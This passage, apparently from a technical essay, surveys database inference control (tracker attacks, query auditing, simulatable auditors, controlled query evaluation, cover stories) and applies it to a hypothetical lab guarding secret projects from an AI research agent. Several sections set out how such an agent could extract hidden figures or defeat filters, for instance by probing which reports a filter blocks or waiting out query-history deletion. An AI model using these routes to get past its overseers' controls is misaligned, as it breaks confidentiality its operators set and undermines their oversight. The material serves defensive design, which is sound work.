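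To use a tracker, the agent also has to be able to choose its groups of records. Denning wrote in 1980 that all these attacks relied on the user's control over which records a query covered. Some systems don't give users that control. *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) describes one called SUBJECT, which was built to present data from the 1980 US census. Its operators had calculated the totals in advance and destroyed the tapes of individual records, so nobody could run a tracker on those records.

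The laboratory could similarly replace ledger queries with one fixed table. T6 is the only Architecture project on South, and T9 is the only Post-training project on North, so the table below leaves out those two figures.

| Compartment | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Architecture | 210 | Hidden | 260 |
| Post-training | Hidden | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 345 | 195 | 540 |

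This isn't enough, because the agent can subtract 210 from 260 to get T6's figure. Census agencies prevent this by hiding additional entries, a method called cell suppression. If the laboratory also hides 210 and 45, the agent can no longer find the exact figure, but it can still work out that T6 used between 15 and 95. The inference about the new model M31 in the earlier example needed only the upper limit of 95, so the agent can still make it. The revised table therefore hides the size of T6's gain better than it hides that T6 made a gain.

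Finally, the records have to stay the same during the attack. This is true of the October ledger once the month is over, but not of a live ledger. If T6 uses more chips between two of the agent's queries, the subtraction will give the wrong answer.

A live ledger, however, can reveal a job's chip-hours when it updates. Suppose it charges each job to its project when the job ends, and the job schedule shows that only T6's job ended on South one afternoon. The agent can ask for the South total before and after, and the difference is the job's chip-hours. Both queries cover the same five projects, so a size limit would allow them. Denning and Schlörer thought that a system could probably ignore changes to its records if users couldn't make changes themselves. That seems less safe when a schedule shows users whose records are about to change.

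### From people to programs

In 1979, a person had to work out which queries to ask, but software can now do this. *QuerySnout* (2022) automated the search for queries that expose a person's data and for the rule that combines their answers. Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye (2024) made the search 18 times faster with *QueryCheetah* and tested it on Diffix, a commercial-style query system that refuses small groups, adds noise and rounds its answers. Diffix varies its minimum group size around an average of four records so that users can't be sure what it is. *QueryCheetah* still found attacks, including some that bypass defences Diffix's developers had added after earlier attacks.

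Language-model agents can find such attacks without a special search program. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested six agents that answer questions about company databases. In one type of attack, a user asked a series of permitted queries whose answers together revealed protected records. This worked in 8% to 44% of tests on the four open-source agents, and in 0% and 12% on the two commercial ones. In another, the user gave the agent only a goal and let it plan the queries. This worked in 20% to 40% of tests on the open-source agents, and in 4% and 12% on the commercial ones.

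These rates probably reflect whether the agents cooperated more than whether they could do the arithmetic, which takes a few additions and subtractions. One of the open-source agents often failed to connect to the database at all. When Wang and colleagues changed the model inside another agent, the success rate for attacks that it planned itself fell from 40% to between 4% and 8%. An agent that declines to combine totals gives some protection against the person directing it, but none if the agent itself is the adversary, since the ledger would have given it the same totals either way.

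### Secrets that aren't totals

A tracker can recover only what queries can count or add up, but this includes some facts that aren't numbers. Schlörer's counting method can show whether a patient has a particular diagnosis if the database has a diagnosis field. If the laboratory's ledger had a field for each project's technique, the agent could use counts to learn whether T6 was working on attention. The laboratory can prevent this by leaving such fields out of the ledger, since it doesn't need them to divide its chips.

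Most algorithmic insights aren't stored in any database field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude computing power and raw data from their definition of an insight, so T6's 50,000 chip-hours wouldn't count as one. The attention design would count, but the agent can't work it out by subtracting totals.

The agent still learns more from the exact figure than it did from the upper limit of 95. On the same assumptions as before, it can now estimate the Architecture team's saving on M31 at about three quarters, rather than just more than half. It cannot learn how the team did this by querying the ledger further.

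## Auditing the history of queries

Size limits fail because the system judges each query by itself. To address this, the system can record every answer and refuse a query when its answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. Researchers call this query auditing. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) defines auditing more broadly, as examining past actions to check that they followed official policy. In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes offline auditing, which finds breaches after they happen, from online auditing, which checks each query before the system answers it. Online auditing can prevent a breach, but it must be fast enough to run while the user waits for an answer.

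### Limits on overlap

The simplest way to use a history is to compare each new query set with the earlier ones. Tracker attacks tend to use query sets that share most of their records. In the search for Dodd's salary, for example, the two query sets differed only by Dodd. A system could therefore refuse any query whose set shares more than r records with an earlier set.

*Secure Databases* works out how much protection this gives. Suppose that every query asks for a sum over exactly k records, that no two queries share more than r records, and that the user already knows l of the values. To find a new value, the user needs at least this many queries:

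1 + (k − (l + 1))/r

The proof counts how often each record appears. Every record in the user's calculation has to cancel out, except the target and the l records the user already knows. A record can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query contains k records, so at least k − (l + 1) of them must appear again, and each later query can repeat at most r of them.

Other sources give the bound in different forms. Adam and Wortmann (1989) state it as 1 + (k − 1)/r, the case where the user knows nothing in advance. The textbook formula that Augsten (2016) reproduces in *Statistical Databases* has k − 2 instead of k − 1, which matches a user who already knows one value.

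With groups of 100 and an overlap of at most 10, the bound is only 11 queries, which a program can send in a moment. Adam and Wortmann concluded that the bound was no practical hindrance for typical values.

Even a very small overlap doesn't make the answers safe. Suppose a user receives three totals, each over two records:

- x₁ + x₂ = 5
- x₂ + x₃ = 7
- x₁ + x₃ = 8

Any two of these queries share only one record. But adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives 2x₁ = 6, so x₁ = 3, and the other two values follow.

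Dobkin, Jones and Lipton extended this to groups of any size k. The user arranges k(k − 1) records in a grid with k − 1 rows and k columns, and picks a target record outside the grid. The user asks for the total of each row, and for the total of each column plus the target. Adding the column answers and subtracting the row answers cancels the grid and leaves k times the target. No two queries share more than one record. For groups of ten, the attack takes 19 queries and needs 91 records, while the lower bound is 10 queries.

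A user may be able to infer individual values without choosing the groups. In another example from Dobkin and colleagues, nine political donors each have an industry, a party leaning, a region and a level of favour with the administration. The database gives only the total contributions for each category, which makes 12 totals covering three donors each. Together, these totals determine all nine contributions. Seeing this takes several steps of algebra, and Dobkin and colleagues regarded the obscurity of such attacks as evidence of how hard databases would be to secure.

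The compute ledger is vulnerable to the three-query attack. Suppose the laboratory lets the agent ask for the combined usage of two hidden projects at a time, as long as no two queries share more than one project. The agent learns that T6 and T8 together used 70 thousand chip-hours, T6 and T10 used 75 thousand, and T8 and T10 used 45 thousand. It can then calculate that T6 alone used (70 + 75 − 45) / 2 = 50 thousand.

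If every group must instead contain exactly three hidden projects, letting any two groups share at most one project keeps the exact figures safe. At most four such groups fit among six projects, and no combination of their totals reveals a single project's figure. But this rule is very restrictive. The hidden projects on the South cluster are T6, T8 and T10, and those in Post-training are T8, T9 and T10. These groups share two projects, so the agent could have the total for South or the total for Post-training, but not both.

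Adam and Wortmann describe the same problem in a hospital, where the system couldn't release statistics both for all patients and for those receiving a particular treatment. The system would also have to keep a profile of every user and compare each new query with all that user's earlier ones.

### The audit of sums

An overlap limit refuses many harmless queries because it doesn't check whether the answers can be combined to expose anyone. According to Boenisch, Munz and colleagues (2021), in *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, Denning doubted in 1981 that a system could ever make this check efficiently at the time of a query. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, published a method for making this check for sums. Earlier proposals had relied on someone reading the query logs.

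Their method, known as audit expert, treats each answered query as an equation. For a database of n records, the system writes the query as a row of n numbers, with a 1 for each record in the query set and a 0 for every other record. It stores these rows in a matrix and handles a new query as follows:

1. It subtracts multiples of the stored rows from the new row to remove whatever the user could already calculate.
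2. If only zeros remain, the user could have worked out the answer from earlier ones, so the system gives it.
3. Otherwise, it adds the remaining row to the matrix and simplifies all the rows again.
4. If any row now has a single nonzero entry, the user could calculate that record's value. The system refuses the query and restores the old matrix.

The span of the answered queries is the set of rows a user can form by adding and subtracting multiples of them. The system refuses a query when a row representing a single record would enter the span. In the three-record example, the first two queries reduce to the first two rows below. Subtracting the first row from the new query leaves the last row.

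| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored row | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stored row | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What remains of the query x₁ + x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last row contains only x₃, so the system refuses the query. The test depends only on which records the queries cover, so the system would have refused whatever the three values were, and the refusal reveals nothing about them.

The matrix never needs more than n rows, however many queries the user asks. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) states that checking a new query takes at most on the order of n² steps, or mn² for m queries. Checking one query therefore takes up to about 100 steps for ten records and a trillion for a million records. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the method for small databases. According to Adam and Wortmann, later work reduced the number of steps to the order of n for queries that cover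 a consecutive range of records, as long as there are fewer than n queries.

The order of the queries matters because answering an early one may rule out answering a more useful one later. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that choosing which queries to answer to release as much information as possible without exposing a record is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

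In the laboratory, the audit would start by treating the agent's own four projects as known, which leaves six columns. Suppose the agent then asks these queries:

| Query | Hidden projects covered | Their total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| South cluster | T6, T8, T10 | 95 | Answer |
| Post-training | T8, T9, T10 | 80 | Answer |
| Architecture | T5, T6, T7 | 260 | Answer |
| North cluster | T5, T7, T9 | 245 | Answer, as it follows from the first three |
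| Architecture projects on North | T5, T7 | 210 | Refuse, as it would give T6 |

The agent gets all four totals the laboratory needs for planning, far more than the overlap limit allowed. The audit also stops the tracker attack. Once the agent has the two cluster totals, the system refuses "T6 or North" because subtracting the North total would leave T6.

But the agent can now work out that T6 used exactly 15 thousand chip-hours more than T9, since South and Post-training differ only in those two projects. If it learns either figure from another source, it can calculate the other. The system can take this into account only if someone records what the agent has learned elsewhere.

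### Ranges, maximums and yes-or-no values

Audit expert checks only for exact values, but a narrow range can be just as revealing. In an example from Li and colleagues, sales of car models A and C total 200, and sales of models A and B total 4,200. The audit would allow both queries because the totals don't reveal any model's exact sales. But since sales can't be negative, A sold at most 200, so B sold between 4,000 and 4,200.

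A system can also check whether its answers would confine a value to a narrow range. For each record, it calculates the smallest and largest values that fit all the answers and any known limits, and refuses the query if the gap is too small. When the values are real numbers, each calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But every record needs two, and Li and colleagues put the total computation for m queries over n records on the order of mn^5.5. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the existing audits for ranges as requiring a lot of time and memory.

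The four ledger totals leave T6 between 15 and 95, and the upper limit still supports the agent's earlier inference about M31. A range audit could refuse the South total, but only if the laboratory set a minimum for the upper limit on T6. A rule that T6 must stay uncertain by at least 5% would not help, since a range of 15 to 95 satisfies it. To choose a better threshold, the laboratory would have to know that the agent expected a model like M31 to need about 200, an estimate that comes from other files.

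Other kinds of query, such as maximums, need other tests. In an example from Shmatikov, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is 9, and the larger of x₁ and x₃ is 4. The second answer shows that x₁ is at most 4, so x₂ must be 9. A history of only maximum queries is easy to audit. The system finds the lowest upper bound that the answers place on each record, then checks whether any answer could have come from only one record in its group.

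Auditing becomes much harder when users can ask for both sums and maximums. If two values add up to 10 and the larger is 5, both must be 5, though neither answer shows this alone. Francis Chin proved in 1986 that deciding whether a mixed history of sums and maximums determines any individual value is NP-hard.

Sums also become hard to audit when the values are yes or no, recorded as 1 or 0. Shmatikov gives this example:

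- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the values can be any real numbers, there are many solutions and the sum audit finds nothing wrong. But if every value is 0 or 1, the user can work out every value. The last two equations show that x equals y, so the first equation forces x and y to be 0 and w to be 1, and z must then be 1.

Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, describe the general problem. Given n variables, each 0 or 1, and the totals for a list of groups of these variables, an auditor must decide whether any variable has the same value in every solution that matches the totals. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2000 that this problem is coNP-complete, so it has no fast general method unless P = NP. A proof that the totals reveal no variable's value can still be short, because it only has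 to give, for each variable, two solutions in which that variable differs. The hard part is finding those solutions or showing that they don't exist.

Jonsson and Krokhin extended the analysis to other kinds of query about attributes with finitely many values. They identified all the kinds for which auditing is fast, and showed that auditing the rest is coNP-complete if a certain conjecture holds. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved the conjecture in 2017. For some kinds of query, checking whether the answers leave only one possible value is easy, but checking whether they leave at most two is hard.

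These results concern the worst case as databases grow, so we can infer little from them about a small table. If the ledger had a yes-or-no column, the six hidden projects could have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of values, and a computer could try them all. Larger tables may have structure that makes auditing easier. For example, Li and colleagues showed that auditing whole numbers is fast when every query covers a consecutive range, such as the jobs that ended between two dates.

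A system can also use a quick test and accept that it will sometimes refuse harmless queries. Shmatikov describes one for yes-or-no values, due to Kleinberg and colleagues. The history is safe if every record can be paired with another that has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values wouldn't change any answer, so the answers can't reveal which record has which value.

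### History files in LOCK Data Views

All these methods audit statistical queries. In a multilevel database, users read individual rows, and designers had no equivalent of the span. Honeywell's multilevel database, LOCK Data Views, was an early attempt to use query history despite this.

According to Ashby and colleagues, the system kept history files of which data files it had used to answer LOW users. When those users had seen enough to compromise protected data, the system could raise the level of the querying process, the label on the answer or the label on the file. The designers treated inference and aggregation as two aspects of one problem, so they used the same history for both.

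The database ran on LOCK, a secure computer designed to meet the A1 standard. LOCK could force an operation through a fixed series of programs, each with access only to certain types of data. That should have made it hard for a query to bypass the history check.

The weak point of auditing was deciding how much a user could retrieve before they could infer protected information. The system can calculate this from the queries when users request sums. When they request files, someone has to specify beforehand which combinations would reveal which protected facts, and the system can't catch a combination that nobody thought of.

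Ashby and colleagues listed three drawbacks of auditing as a control on inference. It may be too cumbersome in practice. It catches only a narrow class of inferences, because it depends on a violation showing up as abnormal behaviour in the records. And the longer the system keeps its histories, the more data it has to store. They added that the method didn't deal with users who each retrieve part of the information. As a side benefit, they thought the risk of discovery might deter people from attempting such inferences.

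In a separate discussion of audit logs, they warned that a determined adversary could avoid detection by gathering data slowly and carefully. How long to keep histories is therefore a security decision as well as a storage one. If the laboratory deleted its query history every 90 days, the agent could ask for one October total now and the other after the record of the first was deleted. October's figures won't have changed by then, so the laboratory has to keep the history for as long as the figures are secret.

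### Auditing an agent's tool calls

By 1989, auditing had a poor reputation. Adam and Wortmann thought it impractical except for a centralised database with few users and one confidential attribute, although they considered it too early to rule the method out. The compute ledger is such a database, with ten records and one sensitive column. Computing is also much cheaper now, and even the range audit would take almost no computing time. The doubts of Surapani and colleagues about checking queries against earlier ones therefore don't apply to this tool.

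The laboratory can also keep the history complete, as long as it records sub-agents' queries together with those of the agent that started them. The audit works out what anyone could calculate from the answers, so it doesn't need access to the agent's reasoning. A sum audit added to a gateway such as Wu's FactGate, which only counts facts, could check what the totals reveal when combined.

Adam and Wortmann, following Denning, observe that people rarely know exactly which records each query covers, so the sum audit may give more protection in practice than in theory. The laboratory shouldn't count on that extra protection, because the agent knows every project's cluster and compartment.

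The other is the attack on a live ledger, in which the agent asks for the South total before and after a job ends. If the matrix has one column per project, the second request looks like a repeat of the first, so the system answers it. The matrix needs a new column for every charge to the ledger so that the system recognises the second request as a new query.

Most of what the agent reads has no columns. Suppose T4's files contain a note that the Architecture team wants more whole books in the data, the job schedule shows that T7's training has just ended, and the next model in the evaluation results is much better at questions about long documents. The agent can conclude that T7 is about longer documents, which is HIGH. The note can't be written as a row of numbers, and there is no fixed list of ways to combine it with the other two records. The sum audit can be complete because it only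 has to consider addition and subtraction, but no comparable test exists for prose or code.

Ashby and colleagues doubted that administrators would have the time or ability to spot a subtle attempt at inference in the logs. A language model could do some of this work. It could read the agent's whole history after each tool call and compare it with a list of facts that the laboratory wants to protect. This seems better suited to the problem than judging each request separately, which would miss attacks built from harmless subtasks, like the one Tallam cites.

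A model could also pass information to the formal audit. If a meeting note mentions that T6 and T8 used about 70 thousand chip-hours between them, the model could recognise this as a total and add the corresponding row to the matrix. The audit would then do the arithmetic, so the model would only need to interpret the note correctly.

A language model auditing the history couldn't supply the sum audit's guarantee. The sum audit allows a query only if no calculation on the totals can reveal any single record's exact value. A language model's approval would mean only that it had failed to find an inference, and the agent may be better at finding them. There is also no way to compress a history of prose as Chin and Ozsoyoglu compressed a history of sums. Their matrix keeps everything relevant to the test in at most n rows, whereas a summary of a thousand documents would omit details that might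 later complete an inference. The model would have to reread the full history, which becomes slower and more expensive as the history grows, or it would miss some cases where an agent gathers information gradually.

The laboratory could instead use the auditor as a test attacker, giving a model only what the agent has read and asking it to guess what T7 is about. If the model repeatedly guesses right and can point to the records it used to reach that answer, the laboratory has found an inference channel and knows which files to restrict. If the model guesses wrong, the laboratory learns much less, because a stronger model might succeed with the same files.

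## What refusals and cover stories reveal

A system that audits its queries has to refuse some of them, and a refusal can disclose the secret. Shmatikov gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user learns that three values add up to 15 and then asks for the largest, but the system refuses. The largest value must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer wouldn't let the user determine any particular value, because the user couldn't tell which of the three was the largest. If it were exactly 5, the answer would reveal that all three values are 5, so the system refuses only in that case. A user who knows how the system decides can therefore work out all three values from the refusal.

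A refusal can also reveal values when combined with a later answer. Suppose every value lies between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any query that would let a user place a value within a range one unit wide. If it refuses to give d₁ + d₂, the sum must be at most 1 or at least 199, because any sum in between would have been safe to give. So d₁ and d₂ are either both at most 1 or both at least 99. The system then answers that d₂ + d₃ = 50, which would be safe without the earlier refusal. But this answer rules out d₂ being 99 or more, so d₁ and d₂ are both at most 1, and d₃ is between 49 and 50.

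### Deciding without the data

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing* (2005) and published a fuller version as *Denials leak information* (2013). An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to answer a new query using only that query, the earlier queries and the replies to them, without consulting the stored data or the true answer to the new query. The user has the same information and could run a copy of the auditor to predict each decision, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

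A designer can build such an auditor by having it consider every answer that fits the earlier replies and refuse if any such answer would expose a value. In Nissim's example, 5 is a possible answer, so the auditor refuses to give the largest value even if the three values are really 2, 4 and 9.

A query for a maximum can have infinitely many possible answers, but Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that the auditor needs to test only the earlier answers about overlapping groups, one value between each neighbouring pair of those answers, one value below the lowest and one above the highest. Suppose the larger of x₁ and x₂ is 9, and the user asks for the larger of x₁ and x₃. An answer of 9 would reveal none of the three values. A smaller answer would show that x₂ is 9, and a larger one would give x₃. The auditor can cover these three cases by testing 8, 9 and 10, and it refuses the query because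 8 and 10 would each reveal a value.

The sum audit in the previous section is already simulatable, but a rule against revealing that a value lies in a narrow range is much harder to enforce that way. If values lie between 0 and 100, the sum of any group could be 0, which would reveal every value in it. An auditor that refused whenever a harmful answer was possible would have to refuse every sum.

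Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore introduced a probabilistic definition of compromise. They assume the data come from a known probability distribution and divide the range of values into small intervals. For each record and interval, they compare the probability that the value lies there before and after the user sees the answers. A compromise occurs if the ratio moves too far from 1. The auditor has to keep the chance of any compromise below a set limit over a fixed number of queries.

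To do this for sums, the auditor generates random datasets that fit the earlier answers and calculates the new query's answer on each. It refuses if too many of those answers would cause a compromise. A total of exactly 0 is still possible, but so unlikely that it no longer blocks the query. The guarantee assumes the user knows nothing about the records beyond the distribution and the answers.

The drawback of simulatable auditing is that the system also refuses queries whose true answers would have been harmless. How many it refuses depends on the data. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that a system can audit sum queries on large databases with few refusals. This is less encouraging for the laboratory's ledger, which has only ten records.

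*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) describes a different approach, in which the system calculates everything that a refusal reveals and accounts for it when auditing later queries. In the example with values from 0 to 100, it would account for the refusal of d₁ + d₂ before deciding whether to release d₂ + d₃. This requires solving a series of optimisation problems, but it works for several kinds of query, including sums and maximums.

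### Two records with the same key

In a multilevel database, rejecting a new record can reveal an existing one. Suppose a table of starships contains a Secret record for the *Enterprise*, and an Unclassified user who can't see it tries to add a ship with that name. An ordinary database would reject the entry because each key must be unique, and the user would learn that a hidden *Enterprise* exists. A Trojan horse with Secret access could also send coded messages by adding and removing names, which an Unclassified user could read by testing which names are rejected.

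In *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, Sandhu and Jajodia reviewed the options for handling this situation. The system could overwrite the Secret record, but this would destroy data. The SWORD project proposed blocking all new Unclassified ship records once the table held any Secret one, which would make the table almost useless to Unclassified users. The remaining option is polyinstantiation, in which the database keeps two or more records with the same key and tells them apart by their labels.

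| Starship (key) | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | Unclassified |
| Enterprise | Spying | Rigel | Secret |

The Unclassified user sees only the first row and has no sign that the second exists. A user with a Secret clearance sees both but can't tell from the table whether there are two ships with the same name, one ship with a false public mission, or a mistake in one of the rows.

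Designers can avoid the conflict by planning for it, for example by reserving names beginning with A to E for Unclassified ships and F to T for Secret ones. The system would then reject an Unclassified *Galileo* whether or not a Secret *Galileo* existed. Like a simulatable auditor, it would decide without looking at the hidden records. Sandhu and Jajodia stress that designers must do this beforehand, because once an Unclassified user tries to add a name already in use, the system can't reject it securely.

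*Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1991) proposes a visible entry reading "restricted" for individual values. Someone with a Secret clearance first logs in at the Unclassified level and marks the ship's destination as restricted, then logs in at the Secret level and enters the real destination. Unclassified users can see that the destination is secret, and the system rejects any attempt to change it. This reveals that a secret value exists, but only because a trusted person has decided to reveal it. Ordinary Unclassified programs can't remove the mark because doing so requires a special privilege.

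Rejections can also reveal the labelling rules. Burns, who edited the papers from the 1991 workshop, suggested there that the system reject or upgrade entries that LOW users had labelled too low. Lunt pointed out in a summary that users could watch which entries the system accepted and infer a sensitive rule, such as that all flights to Baghdad are Top Secret. SeaView avoided this by giving the rules their own labels.

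### Cover stories

Polyinstantiation also lets a database give LOW users a cover story, a false but plausible record in place of a secret one. Blaustein and colleagues illustrate this with Flight 007 from Roswell to Area 51, whose Top Secret cargo is debris from an alien spacecraft. Ground crew with Secret clearances may see the crates and know their weight, so a blank cargo field would make them curious. The database instead shows them a cargo of weather balloon debris.

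A cover story has to fit everything else the user can see. Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense gave an example in the proceedings of an IFIP conference (1992). One table describes a flight as a mission carrying medical supplies to Europe. Other Unclassified tables give the flight's pilot, the pilot's unit and the unit's usual mission, which is reconnaissance. Anyone who joins the tables can work out that the supply mission is a cover story.

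In Binns's other example, a true detail in the cover story helps reveal the secret. A unit's specialty, the Russian language, is Confidential, so its Unclassified record lists the specialty only as "language". The record also includes the unit's real telephone number so that it is useful. The Unclassified phone book lists an employee named Smith at that number, and a table of qualifications shows that Smith's specialty is Russian. Most cover stories need some true details to be believable, and each detail may link to another table.

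Cover stories can also confuse the people who are cleared to know the truth. Blaustein and colleagues describe an operator who learns that the *Enterprise* will go on a spying mission but enters this at the Top Secret level by mistake. Another operator enters its new destination, Rigel, at the Secret level. Meanwhile, an Unclassified user registers a new supply ship as the *Defiant*, not knowing that a secret military ship already has that name. The table now looks like this:

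| Starship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Spying | Talos | Top Secret |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Rigel | Secret |
| Defiant | Repair | Talos | Secret |
| Defiant | Blank | Talos | Unclassified |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | Unclassified |

Suppose an enemy attacks Talos and a commander needs to know which ships are nearby. None of the rows records that the *Enterprise* is going to spy at Rigel, and the commander can't tell from them whether there are two ships called *Defiant* or one ship with a cover story. Software written for ordinary databases may also behave unpredictably when it finds two records with the same key.

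Designers tried to limit the confusion. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command was building a system that required cover stories but showed cleared users only the highest-level version of a record. Sandhu and Jajodia proposed that the database create a second version of a record only when a cleared user explicitly asked for one, and keep at most one version per label. This would prevent unplanned duplicates, but it wouldn't stop an operator from entering the spying mission at the wrong level.

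### Refusing and lying by rule

A person chooses the false information in a cover story, whereas in controlled query evaluation the system determines when to refuse a question or give a false answer. It holds a list of possible secrets and a record of what the user knows, including all its earlier replies. Before each reply, it checks whether the user could deduce a secret. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusals in 1983. *Foundations of secure deductive databases* (Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 1995) developed a version that can lie. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) brought refusal, lying and a combination of the two into one framework.

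Biskup (2016), in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, uses the medical record of a patient, Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. A database user already knows that a broken arm means a low workload and a broken leg means high costs. The secret is that Lisa has both a low workload and high costs. The user asks whether her arm is broken, and the system truthfully answers yes. The user then asks about her leg, and a second "yes" would reveal the secret.

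If the system refused only when the true answer was harmful, the refusal would show that Lisa's leg was broken. The refusal method therefore checks both possible answers, "yes" and "no", and refuses if either would reveal a secret, so it would refuse even if her leg were healthy. Under the lying method, the system would answer "no" in both cases, so a user who knew the rule would learn nothing from the answer.

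Lying becomes harder with several secrets. Suppose A and B are both secret and both true. The user asks whether at least one of them is true, and the system answers yes, since this proves neither. The user then asks about A, and the system lies and answers no. The user can now deduce B. To prevent this, the lying method must also protect the statement that at least one secret is true, so it would have lied in answer to the first question. The combined method can answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second, because yes would reveal A and no would imply B.

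| Method | When it withholds the truth | What the user must not know at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It refuses if either "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret | Any one of the secrets |
| Lying | It lies if the truth would show that at least one secret is true | That at least one secret is true |
| Combination | If the truth would reveal a secret, it lies when the lie is safe and otherwise refuses | Any one of the secrets |

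Biskup reports that all three methods preserve confidentiality in the sense that the user can never be certain a secret is true. For each secret, there is an alternative database in which the secret is false, which fits what the user knew at the start and would have produced exactly the same replies. But that alternative may be very unlikely, so the user could still be almost certain. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* describes a stricter standard called full deniability, which is meant to keep users from learning anything about sensitive data through its links to other data.

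All three methods also need an accurate list of what the user knew at the start. If the user had already seen Lisa with her leg in plaster, the truthful answer about her arm would reveal the rest of the secret. The methods can protect secrets even from a user who knows how they work. Biskup and Weibert, who studied refusal, assume the user knows both the list of possible secrets and the algorithm.

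The methods assume that the user can draw every logical conclusion. This is a safe assumption about an AI agent, but it makes the checks require a lot of computation. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proved that answering securely in their simplest yes-or-no setting is NP-complete. More recently, *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) applied the methods to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and how they relate.

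### Refusals in the laboratory

An access check that uses only fixed labels is simulatable. If the agent in the Data compartment asks for one of T6's files, the gateway refuses whatever the file contains, because T6 belongs to Architecture, and the agent already knows that. But the gateway has to give the same reply when the file doesn't exist. Otherwise, if the agent asks for a T6 file called "new-attention-results" and gets "permission denied" instead of "not found", it learns what T6 is about.

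A shared list of experiment names causes the same problem as the starship table, since the agent can try likely names and see which ones another team has taken. The laboratory can prevent this with very little effort by starting each name with its compartment.

The range audit of the compute ledger is harder to fix. Suppose the laboratory refuses any total that would show that T6 used less than 100 thousand chip-hours. The agent asks for the South total, and the system refuses because the hidden projects there used 95 thousand between them. An agent that knows the rule can conclude from the refusal that those projects used less than 100 thousand, which is enough for its earlier inference about M31. A simulatable audit would have to refuse the South total every month, however much T6 used, unless the laboratory adopted a probabilistic rule.

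A filter that reads the secret before deciding has a more serious version of the same flaw. Suppose the filter is a language model that knows the subjects of all ten projects and blocks any report that reveals a hidden one. The agent writes that T7 is about speech, and the filter allows it, but when the agent writes that T7 is about longer documents, the filter blocks it. With a list of twenty likely subjects, the agent could identify the right one by submitting a report for each and seeing which one the filter blocked.

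The filter should instead block any claim about T7's subject, whether true or false. The laboratory can give it a list of questions that reports may not answer, such as "What is T7 about?", without giving it the answers. This is the same idea as checking both "yes" and "no" in Lisa's case. The filter would also block some useful discussion, such as a note about which team might want more books in the training data.

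The same problem affects the test attacker in the previous section, a model that tries to guess T7's subject from the files the agent has read. If the laboratory withdraws files only after a correct guess, an agent that notices the change can infer that those files were revealing. Running the test before giving the agent access would be safer.

### The cost of false research records

A laboratory could try to hide T6's breakthrough with a cover story that lists the project as a larger standard model and reports that it used 150 thousand chip-hours in October instead of 50 thousand. The agent would see that this was impossible, because all the hidden projects on South together used less than that. To make the story consistent, the laboratory would also have to add 100 thousand chip-hours to the South total. Unless it kept a second ledger, the people who divide its chips would then be planning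 around computing that nobody had used.

False results could do more damage. If the evaluation table understated M31's scores, the agent might conclude that the methods behind it didn't work and choose worse data for its own projects. It would copy the error into its notes and reports, where other agents might rely on it. Correcting the table later wouldn't correct all of those notes and reports, and someone cleared to see the real scores would have to work out which conclusions had depended on the false ones.

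The agent might also discover the lie. The ground crew in the Flight 007 example have no reason to open the crates, but a research agent's job includes checking surprising results. If the records listed a data mixture as a failure and the agent's own experiment showed that it worked, the agent would either waste time looking for a bug or suspect a cover story. Controlled query evaluation has the same weakness, because the system's record of what the user knows wouldn't include the experiment.

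In a laboratory whose agents build on one another's results, false records would probably do more harm than they prevented. A project codename that suggests nothing about the work is much less risky, since nobody uses it as evidence. Marking a field "restricted" also avoids corrupting results. If the shared table showed this mark under T6's subject, the agent would learn only that it may not see the subject, which it already knows.

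## Noisy answers and the reconstruction of records

An auditor that refuses queries can be slow, and its refusals can reveal what it is supposed to hide. Designers of statistical databases could instead add a small error to every answer, so that a user who combined the answers would get only a rough figure for any one record.

According to Boenisch and colleagues, interest in protecting data query by query died down after Denning expressed doubts about auditing in 1981, and did not revive until 2006. Most organisations that released data instead altered a whole table first and let people run any queries on the altered version.

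### The Census Bureau's public files

The US Census Bureau has to publish data without exposing any person or organisation. Ashby and colleagues describe how it did this with a separate public file, so that outsiders never queried the main database. The Bureau typically started with a random sample of records and removed names, exact addresses and social security numbers. It then used methods such as these:

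- **Subsampling.** The Bureau drew a second random sample from the first and removed records with extreme values. Someone who found a record that resembled a neighbour couldn't be sure the neighbour was in the file at all.
- **Compression.** It merged detailed entries, for example by reporting income for five-year periods instead of every year.
- **Perturbation.** It rounded numbers or inserted invented records.
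- **Slicing.** It divided the file into several smaller ones, which made it harder to see all of a person's details together.

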